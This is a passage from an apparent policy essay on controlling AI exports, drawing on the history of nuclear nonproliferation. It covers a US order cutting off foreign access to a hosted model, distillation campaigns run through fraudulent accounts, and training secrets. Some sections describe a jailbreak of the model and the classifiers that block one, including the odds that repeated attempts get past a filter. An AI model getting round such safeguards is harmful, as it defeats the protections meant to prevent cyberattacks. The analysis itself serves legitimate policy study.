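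Nobody has publicly shown a jailbreak of Fable 5 that went that far. Anthropic says government testers agreed that the model's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", both before and after the company improved them. If so, it is hard to see why the order was so urgent.

### A licence requirement for one company

BIS normally controls a technology by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. It can instead send a single company a confidential "is informed" letter requiring a licence for particular transactions. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public comment. BIS had used such letters for chips, including some sent to Nvidia in 2025 about exports to China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Kessler said the letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

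Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

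Neither ground fits the order well. The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, but Lutnick's order applied to foreigners of every nationality, including Canadians. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. As for the section on emerging technologies, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the law requires (Rep. Liccardo's office's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).

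### Whether using a model exports it

The order's biggest legal weakness is that nothing obviously leaves the country when a foreigner uses a hosted model. Three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, long left rented chips outside the rules. Under the same opinions, remote use of software is not an export if the user does not receive the software or the technology behind it. All three were still on the BIS website in June.

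Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control:

| What a licence would control | Whom it would affect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who work with them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Foreign users who get such answers | Does not justify a ban on all use unless the filters fail |
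| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS had not treated remote use as an export |

Lutnick's letter named the two models and made no mention of particular answers, so it comes closest to the third.

The government relies on the idea of a "deemed export" for foreigners inside the United States. If an American company releases controlled technology to a Canadian in Boston, the law treats it as an export to Canada. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that letting someone use Fable 5 does not release any technology. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release if it doesn't reveal the technology, and a user who sends a question and reads the answer never sees the weights or the code.

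The government could reply that distillation lets a user copy part of a model's ability from its answers. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer runs a version called object code, which people mostly cannot read. The deemed-export rule covers source code and expressly excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make sharing a model's answers a release either.

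The Remote Access Security Act would remove much of this difficulty. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026), and PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* lists it as before the Senate's banking committee. The bill would add "remote access" to the activities that BIS can license and punish. U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* defines this as a foreign person's access to a controlled item:

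- through a network connection, including a cloud service;
- from somewhere other than where the item is;
- where the commerce secretary has determined that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

Read literally, this includes a Canadian in Boston who uses a server in Virginia. The secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned rules, but would not need their approval. The bill's supporters mostly talk about chips. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), for example, supports the bill as a way to stop adversaries from remotely using chips they cannot buy. The bill sets no standard for deciding which AI models are dangerous, and a company would still have to find out which of its users are foreign.

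Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS did not already have this power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency arguably already has.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued, asking a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order and arguing in part that it exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge ruled on whether using a model counts as exporting it, so BIS could send another company the same letter.

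### Trusted partners first

Ten days before Lutnick's first letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. It directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. Developers and officials would also choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have made the framework compulsory without a statute.

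OpenAI, the next developer with a major model ready, released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. The company objected to making such vetting the long-term norm (RANE, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). The administration cleared a general release on 8 July.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that, in practice, developers now need the government's permission. The Center regularly criticizes the administration, but Kessler said something similar. According to S&P Global, when a congressman asked what would make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that developers now knew BIS could restrict a model's spread if they did not follow the executive order's process.

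The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but had not published it by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, asks which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Officials are also keeping secret the tests that decide which models count as advanced. This secrecy has some justification, since a developer that knew the tests could tune its model to stay just below the threshold, much as Nvidia designed chips to fall outside the export rules. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials could keep the detailed tests secret and publish a simpler measure, based on computing or ability, so that developers at least know whether they face government review.

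A foreign government that wants early access to an American model does not know what it would have to do to qualify. The criteria for receiving an enrichment plant are public, although nuclear suppliers also keep plenty of discretion.

### Comparison with a black-box enrichment plant

Hosted access is a stricter version of the black-box terms on which Urenco supplies centrifuges. A black-box plant still stands on the buyer's territory, and the government there could seize it, expel the supplier's staff and try to enrich further. Foreign users of Fable 5 hold no part of the model that could be seized. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes the export as access to a capability, with the weights staying on the developer's servers.

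A foreign customer is therefore much like a foreign shareholder in Eurodif, the French enrichment plant whose partners could claim its product but could not see its technology. Iran, one of those partners, found that it also depended on France's goodwill. America's allies learned the same in June, when a dispute between the US government and a California company lost them a tool for defending their networks.

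The developer can also watch how customers use the model, which chip sellers and cloud operators mostly cannot do. Anthropic can read the requests that customers send to Fable 5, and it requires that their data be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. This allows better inspection than anything available for chips or weights, but the developer does the inspecting, and a foreign government may not want an American company to keep its questions for a month.

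The comparison between enriched fuel and a hosted model is weakest on what the customer receives. Fuel enriched to 4% cannot explode, and its buyer would need an enrichment plant to make it dangerous, so the supplier only has to control the enrichment level and keep the means of production out of the buyer's hands. The supplier of a hosted model also has to check every answer, because the output can be harmless advice or a working program for breaking into a hospital's computers.

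### One model for defenders and attackers

Ordinary requests are the hardest to classify. A request to find the flaws in a program could come from a defender who wants to repair them or an attacker who wants to break in. Even code that exploits a flaw has a defensive use, because engineers run it to confirm that the flaw is real and that their repair works. Defensive and malicious requests differ mainly in whether the person has permission to test the system, which the model usually cannot check.

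Anthropic's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that read the exchange and block it if it looks dangerous. They block plainly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, as well as ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities, and some that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group a safety margin and made it unusually wide for Fable 5. Anthropic believes the Amazon jailbreak elicited only borderline behaviour that the classifiers block out of caution.

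The safety margin works somewhat like the 20% enrichment cap. Both set the limit short of the real danger, so someone who crosses it has not yet done much harm and the supplier has time to respond. But nobody can measure how far a question about a piece of code is from an attack, whereas engineers can calculate how much work separates 20% uranium from weapon-grade.

A wide margin is costly because attackers are rare. Suppose users send a million security-related requests a day, of which 1,000 come from attackers, and the classifier blocks 99% of the attackers' requests and 5% of everyone else's. It then stops

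1,000 × 0.99 = 990 dangerous requests

999,000 × 0.05 = 49,950 legitimate ones

In this illustrative example, about 98% of the people it blocks have done nothing wrong, and ten dangerous requests still get through. In June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but admitted that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

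Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. On a hosted service, the developer can easily spot a hundred blocked requests from one account and close the account. The attacker can then open new accounts, but doing so takes time and money.

Anthropic expects people to keep finding jailbreaks, so it wants a common way to decide which ones matter. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a score based on how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same work. Such a score would also give governments a more definite basis for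 action than a worrying demonstration.

Safeguards inside the model can therefore separate dangerous uses from legitimate ones only roughly, and they hinder many legitimate users. For work that is too useful to block and too dangerous to offer everyone, Anthropic relies on choosing the customer, which is why Mythos 5 exists. Nuclear suppliers similarly judge the state that wants a plant as well as the plant. Choosing customers is probably the best available way to control hacking tools, but it depends on approved organisations guarding their logins. If Semafor's report of Chinese access to Mythos is right, at least one outsider had already gained access.

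### Off within hours, back within weeks

The episode shows that a government can quickly cut off a hosted model without inspectors or help from allies. Less than five hours after the letter arrived, a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people had stopped working worldwide.

R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because enforcement relies on tracking numbered goods. That is a good objection to controlling a file of weights, but it does not apply to a hosted model, because the company's own servers are the chokepoint. Such an order works only if the developer is within reach of American law and willing to obey, so a similar letter to Moonshot in Beijing would achieve nothing.

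*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) draws the opposite lesson, that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable abilities remained available elsewhere. This is persuasive for the routine work in Amazon's report, which Kimi K2.7 could do, but less so for Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

Sorting users by nationality was a separate problem. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, but not their nationality. Anthropic was already keeping its models from foreign adversaries, according to Axios, but Lutnick's order distinguished between people of different nationalities even within the same US office. With a few months' notice, Anthropic could probably have checked individual subscribers' identity documents, as banks do. Corporate customers would also have had to check their employees'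 nationalities, and a company like Legion, which built its own product on the model, would have had to check everyone who used that product.

The June order therefore showed only that nobody could introduce such a rule overnight. The government ended it after a negotiation about safeguards, so nobody found out whether it could have worked with more preparation. Lutnick first relaxed the order on 26 June, when he stopped sorting people by nationality and approved a list of organisations, including their foreign employees. Such a list is much easier to enforce and closer to how nuclear suppliers choose their customers, but it would not work for a product sold to the general public.

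Cutting off everyone is useful in an emergency, but each cutoff gives customers a reason to depend less on the supplier. Spencer Fane now advises companies to consider requiring AI vendors to show they can switch to another model. The safest substitute would be an open-weight model on the customer's own servers, because the US government could not turn it off with a letter.

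## Training know-how

A state that has chips but cannot get a leading model may try to train its own, which requires training know-how. Nuclear suppliers similarly worry that the buyer of an enrichment plant will learn to build its own, so they try to sell the plant as a black box. AI developers also keep much of their know-how secret, but a valuable training secret can be short enough to explain in one conversation, and their employees often change jobs.

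### Papers, secrets, code and experience

The most basic methods are public. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, so governments can no longer withhold it.

Developers have been more secretive about later improvements. Their unpublished methods include ways to keep a large training run stable, choose and mix the training text, and write practice tasks for the later stages of training. Mozilla found that even companies that release their model weights usually keep their data recipe secret.

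Training code implements these methods, divides the computation among thousands of chips, and restarts it when some fail. A competent team could write its own version in months, whereas it could use a stolen copy immediately.

Researchers learn from experience which results from small experiments will hold up in a large training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites practitioners who say that many do not, so a team with poor judgement wastes a lot of expensive computing.

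The four kinds of know-how do roughly as follows on the four tests:

| | Few holders | Long lead time | Physical inspectability | Clear line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | No | No | No | No |
| Unpublished methods and data recipes | Partly: a small number of companies, mostly in the US and China | Usually months | No | Only for some data |
| Code | Partly: the same companies | Months | Only by searching the owner's computers | No |
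| Staff experience | No: thousands of people or more | Months with experienced recruits, perhaps years without | Inspectors can count people but not what they know | No |

Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number of people who matter to leading AI research. The number could be as low as a few thousand if it includes only technical staff at the leading companies, or as high as tens of millions if it includes every software engineer.

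Data recipes come closest to allowing a clear line between what to restrict and what to leave open. A collection of practice tasks about breaking into computers has a fairly obvious purpose, so a government could restrict it without affecting ordinary research. Restricting a method that makes training cheaper would affect ordinary research too, because the method works for every model.

### How fast a secret loses value

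Researchers call the effect of better methods algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes two ways to measure it. The first is to find newer models that match an older model with less training compute, and the second is to find models that do better with the same amount.

Better methods reduce the compute needed for the same result about threefold a year, according to a 2024 estimate cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a smaller total gain of about 3,360 times, compared with 22,000 times over a decade in the 2024 study. The smaller gain is about 2.25 times a year if spread evenly over ten years.

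Take the run of 10²⁶ operations that needed 32,000 chips for 90 days. To reach the same ability in the same time with later methods, a developer would need:

| Years later | Chips at 3 times a year | Chips at 2.25 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 10,700 | 14,200 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 2,800 |
| 4 | 400 | 1,250 |

The run would fit under the November 2026 limit on rented chips (about 758 H100s) after three and a half years at the faster rate, or a little over four and a half at the slower rate. Neither estimate includes faster chips, which would shorten both times. Leading developers increase their training compute about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A latecomer with a fixed number of chips therefore gains older abilities but falls further behind the leading developers.

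The same rates give a rough idea of how long one secret is worth keeping. If rivals never learn it but otherwise improve at the general rate, they need this long to make up for it:

lead in years = ln(gain) / ln(yearly progress)

The gain here is the factor by which the secret reduces the compute needed. A secret that halves the compute is worth eight to ten months, and one that cuts it tenfold is worth two to three years.

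Gains of that size are rare. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older network design to the transformer, which improved efficiency by a factor of about 350. Most of the rest came from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text, which DeepMind published in 2022. A company that kept a discovery like the transformer to itself might stay ahead for years, but most current secrets probably provide much smaller gains.

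Better methods also help large developers more than small ones. In small runs of 10¹⁶ operations, the decade's progress in methods may have cut the computation needed by a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 from faster hardware. So withholding chips from a state also makes a leaked method less useful to it.

However, discovering a method can take so little hardware that satellites and customs officers would not notice it. Scher cites a finding that around half of the innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide.

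In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and kept both the training method and the model's full reasoning secret. Four months later, DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, with a paper on how it was trained. It is unclear how much of this DeepSeek worked out for itself, because US agencies now accuse it of copying from American models.

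### What distillation can copy

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is common and often legitimate. Developers use it on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

In that February disclosure, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June it told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had held another 28.8 million in about six weeks, according to a Taiwanese news report, 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). By September it had reported nearly 200 million exchanges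 in five campaigns, 151 million of them by Alibaba between May and July, according to a Ukrainian article, Сизов's *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (2026). The June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so adding them could count some exchanges twice.

Anthropic made these attributions itself, and it competes with the companies it accuses. Three US security agencies, NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), later made similar accusations against six Chinese developers in a joint advisory that September. They describe distillation as the core of those developers' strategy and say that it makes their development much faster and cheaper. But nobody has published a measure of how much faster. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role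 in China's wider AI sector.

If each of 200 million exchanges contained 1,000 fragments of text, the copied answers would total 200 billion fragments, a little over 1% of the 15 trillion in the example training run. That would be far too little to replace the first stage of training, in which a model learns language and general knowledge, but a lot for the later stages, where good examples are scarce and expensive. Anthropic reports that the three companies concentrated on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, which developers mostly teach in those later stages.

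Distillation can also recover part of a data recipe. According to Anthropic, people copying a model sometimes use it to produce practice tasks, and DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for use in training.

A copier does not learn the original developer's code or training methods, or which experiments failed. It may therefore need the next American model to make its own next advance. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A copier could still surpass the models it copies in some areas, since it can combine what it takes from several of them with its own training.

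Anthropic argues that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips and therefore strengthens the case for export controls. This is partly right, because the copier first needs a reasonably good model of its own, and having it practise tasks takes a lot of compute. But training on 200 billion fragments of copied text would take only about 1% of the compute used in the example run.

American suppliers do not withhold access uniformly. Anthropic refuses to sell to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but OpenAI and Google confirmed in July that they served the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, 台灣產經新聞網 reports. All three developers do cooperate on detecting distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

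### Employees who leave, and employees who steal

A company can forbid former employees to reveal its secrets, but they still remember what they learned. California, where OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are based, also voids nearly all contracts that would keep them from joining a competitor. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021.

Experienced recruits greatly shorten the time a newcomer needs to develop a model. Three researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded the French company Mistral in April 2023, and it released its first model that September. The model was small, but in Mistral's tests it beat a Meta model almost twice its size.

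Other employees take documents with them. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over about a year while secretly working with Chinese companies. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. Stricter security might have caught the copying sooner, but it would not have stopped Ding from using what he remembered.

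A state may not need recruits from abroad at all. DeepSeek built its team largely from graduates of Chinese universities.

### Whether know-how can be lost

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that nuclear weapons design relies heavily on tacit knowledge, which designers pass on in person. If nobody designed or built a weapon for perhaps two generations, this knowledge could disappear, and even people who still had the drawings would partly have to reinvent the bomb.

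The essay, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), draws on three kinds of evidence. One is the history of the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of an atomic bomb. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000. The physicists understood the nuclear physics fairly well from the start, but casting the metals, shaping the explosives and timing the detonators took far more work than anyone expected.

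The sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American nuclear weapons laboratories. Interviewees said that a new designer needs five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee had tried to put everything into a classified textbook and found it impossible.

Other countries' nuclear weapons programmes also suggest that know-how is hard to transfer. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a spy at Los Alamos, and still took four years to make their own version. Britain took five years, even though it had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos. Iraq bought textbooks, computer programs and specialised equipment but still had no bomb by 1991, partly because it lacked skilled people.

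MacKenzie and Spinardi note limits to this evidence. The Soviet and British figures include the time needed to produce plutonium. Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a reason to stress that computer programs could not replace their judgement. Later programmes also had the great advantage of knowing that a bomb was possible.

The argument that know-how could be lost does not hold for AI at present, because losing it would require a worldwide halt in training lasting decades, and training is expanding everywhere. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* discusses where a would-be nuclear state finds its workforce. A state trying to develop AI can find many of the people it needs in universities and ordinary software companies.

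The narrower claim, that documents alone are not enough, holds up better, but the missing experience is quicker to acquire in AI. The United States carried out about a thousand nuclear tests in 47 years, while a large AI developer could run as many small training experiments in weeks. Code also captures more of the work than a blueprint does. Two bombs built to the same design can differ because the machinists' skill affects the result, whereas two copies of a training program are identical. Running the largest training jobs is still hard to learn without practice, which only organisations with many chips can get.

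### "Born secret" and deemed exports

Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about designing nuclear weapons or producing the material for them is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen thinks of it without government help. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine, and Scher cites it as a precedent for stopping the spread of AI research ideas.

The best-known attempt to enforce the doctrine was in 1979, when the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article in which Howard Morland had pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works. The government won a temporary ban, then dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the doctrine was constitutional. MacKenzie writes that the lawsuit drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of it. The lawsuit also inspired others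 to look for more, and a student found a mistakenly declassified report on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library.

A similar rule for AI would be even harder to enforce, because AI methods come from companies and universities in many countries, whereas atomic secrets came from a closed government programme. AI methods also consist largely of mathematics and code with many ordinary uses. Under such a rule, a graduate student could break the law by emailing a friend an idea for training networks faster.

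The deemed-export rule, which came up in the dispute over Fable 5, is narrower. It fits know-how better than it fits hosted access, because an engineer who explains an unpublished training method to a colleague is clearly releasing technology. If the government controlled that method and the colleague were a Chinese citizen without permanent residence, the conversation would count as an export to China even if it took place in San Francisco. The rule exempts published information and most university research meant for publication.

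Officials would have to specify which methods the rule controlled, and rivals could learn from a precise list which methods to look for. Vague wording would leave employees unsure what they could discuss with colleagues. American AI companies depend heavily on foreign researchers, and some of those who could no longer do their jobs would take their skills elsewhere. The United States made this mistake with the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, whom it held for five years on suspicion of communism before letting him leave for China in 1955. He went on to lead China's missile programme.

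### A proposal to secure algorithms and data

A paper by Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from a proposed international halt to developing superintelligent AI. Limiting chips would not be enough, because better methods would let people do more with the chips they had. The paper therefore lists 28 ways to check or support restrictions on research.

One option is to secure the algorithms and data that leading developers already have. Developers would stop publishing and leaking their methods and would protect valuable data, such as the environments used to train models on tasks. A state that had already stolen some secrets could guard them against further spread. Everyone else would have only what the open-source community knows, which is perhaps several months behind the leaders. Scher expects this to delay a secret project at first but not to give lasting assurance,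 and concedes that small pieces of knowledge are hard to secure.

Other measures on the list would support this one. Officials could review papers before publication, and researchers could work in secure rooms without their own phones or laptops. Inspectors could also review the code of large training runs for undeclared methods. Code review seems the most promising measure because it doesn't require anyone to find out what a researcher knows. If a state developed a new method in secret, inspectors might catch it using the method on a monitored cluster, but it could still use the method on chips they had not found.

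Scher also warns that governments could misuse such measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. This is a serious risk to take for a policy that might gain only a few months.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

Anthropic recently withheld know-how from the public while sharing it with an outside evaluator, METR. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on training methods, computing and unreleased models.

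Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that these confidential details "could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed important evidence it could not discuss. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

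The redactions make METR's conclusions difficult to check. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), they covered the analysis of what might slow further progress, which anyone planning for the next year would want to see. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should obtain the full report. Outsiders also cannot tell whether Anthropic was mainly preventing a dangerous race or protecting its business, since the same redactions would do both.

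METR's published conclusion may have helped Anthropic's competitors, because they now know that AI can substantially speed up AI research. MacKenzie quotes a group of weapons designers who observed that knowing something is possible can focus people's efforts, even if they don't know how it works.

### When AI systems do the research

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

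Faster research would make secrets lose value sooner. Suppose algorithmic progress also doubled in speed, so that the compute needed for a given ability fell ninefold a year instead of threefold. A secret that halves the compute would then be worth about four months instead of eight, and the 32,000-chip run would fit under the rental limit in about 20 months. (METR measured models' abilities, not savings in compute, so this is only an illustration.)

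The leading companies would gain the most from using AI to do research, at least at first, because they have the best models and the most chips to run them on. A latecomer might therefore fall further behind. But a latecomer can undo a policy of withholding just by rediscovering the particular method withheld, and it may already know that the method exists. AI systems could try thousands of variations for it without help from anyone who had worked at a leading company.

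For now, most AI research needs both experts and computing power. Scher expects that once AI systems are good enough at research, computing power alone will be enough. A state could then easily copy AI researchers instead of hiring people or waiting years for them to gain experience.

Scher suggests two defences. An international agreement could keep developers from building such systems, for example by limiting code to 5% of a model's training data and capping scores on tests of AI research. If that failed, governments could try to stop the weights from spreading. Neither would be easy, since coding is one of the main things developers sell and Chinese companies already publish strong coding models. If a published model becomes good enough to do AI research on its own, withholding training know-how will delay only those states that lack the chips to run it.

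## Whether supplier states could agree to withhold AI components

A buyer refused by one supplier will try another, so a policy of withholding lasts only while nearly every supplier keeps to it. Nuclear suppliers mostly kept to theirs, even though they included the United States and the Soviet Union. AI suppliers have no comparable agreement. The United States and some of its allies withhold chips and lithography machines from China, but China makes chips of its own, and Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models. The United States and China might agree to keep the most dangerous AI from terrorists, but they are much less likely to agree on anything that would hold one of them back.

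### Why rival nuclear suppliers cooperated

The superpowers failed to agree at first. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to a study cited in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). In the 1950s both countries shared nuclear technology with allies, including France and China. Soon afterwards they worked together to create the IAEA and put safeguards on such help, according to *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (Colgan and Miller, 2019).

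By the 1960s both superpowers had reason to worry about the spread of nuclear weapons. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* reports that Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, expected that eight more states might have them by 1973, among them Germany, Japan and Sweden. An ally with its own bomb would be harder to control, and the Soviet Union particularly feared a German one. Each superpower could already destroy the other, so both gave up little by agreeing to keep the bomb from other states, and they negotiated the NPT on that basis.

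The same shared interest helped create the Nuclear Suppliers Group. After India's 1974 test, Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, worried that the United States would look like "everyone's maiden aunt" if it pushed for stricter export rules alone. War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War* recounts that his staff suggested recruiting the Soviets first. One American official observed that Soviet policy was no looser than American policy on any kind of nuclear export. In 1977 the Soviet Union gave Washington its evidence that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test, at the risk of exposing a spy. Western pressure stopped the test, although South Africa went on to build six bombs.

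France, an American ally, was harder to recruit. It exported nuclear technology, had refused to sign the NPT, and feared that other countries would see the group as a "cartel" of nuclear haves. West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join without France. National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes how Kissinger won France over, partly by promising that the group would decide by consensus. American officials also thought France had a commercial reason to join, because the spread of enrichment would undermine its investment in enrichment plants. The resulting rules were weak, and the group stopped meeting in 1978 because its members disagreed about what to do next. It resumed only after the Gulf War, when the West discovered the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme.

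Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, attributes this history to competition among suppliers. When many suppliers want the same order, a buyer can play them off against each other to get better terms, including looser conditions on use. A buyer that invites four of ten possible suppliers to bid can choose among 210 combinations. Only great powers can stop this, and it gets harder for them as their number grows and their rivalry intensifies. By Gheorghe's count, seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014, a period in which another state gave them up. These numbers are small, and the first seven states include the United States, which had no possible supplier. But the theory fits the mid-1970s well, when West Germany and France agreed to sell fuel plants to Brazil and Pakistan. In 1976,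 US senator Abraham Ribicoff proposed in *A Market-Sharing Approach to the World Nuclear Sales Problem* that the suppliers share out reactor orders, so that none of them had to offer a fuel plant to win one.

Great powers also lack the means to coerce every state. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that nonproliferation worked because the superpowers colluded against a few holdouts while most states complied voluntarily. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. Fuel sales made this bargain easy to accept for states that mainly wanted electricity.

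### AI controls aimed at another supplier

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes the American chip controls of October 2022 as the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime. The two regimes are similar, but the Soviet Union helped write the nuclear rules, whereas China is the main target of the chip rules. China therefore has a strong incentive to supply whatever the United States withholds, once it can make enough.

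By Gheorghe's reasoning, AI today looks more like the early Cold War than the 1970s, because the two leading powers are intense rivals. Buyers have few alternatives to American chips, since Huawei can barely meet demand in China. If that changes, a government in the Gulf or South-East Asia could ask both the United States and China for bids.

The chip controls also lack inspections. They depend on someone being able to check how buyers use chips after the sale, notice when chips pass through third countries, and stop a restricted company from getting the same computing power another way. Ansari points out that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities. The November 2026 rule on rented chips is meant to fill part of the gap, but it relies on companies to check their own customers, whereas the IAEA sends its own inspectors.

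American policy on chip exports has also been hard for allies to follow, whereas Kissinger could offer France a stable aim. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), Washington keeps changing its rules, which makes planning difficult for partners such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes turning the chip controls into a treaty modelled on the NPT. Article III of the NPT places restrictions on exporting nuclear material and processing equipment to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would likewise refuse to export large quantities of leading AI chips to any state that did not comply with the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. A state that was refused could ask again once it complied.

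The safeguards would grow out of rules that governments apply at home. Developers would have to notify their government before the largest training runs, protect model weights from theft, report on large data centres and share the results of safety tests. The agency would harmonise these rules and later inspect the largest data centres. Belfield would introduce the chip agreement in four phases:

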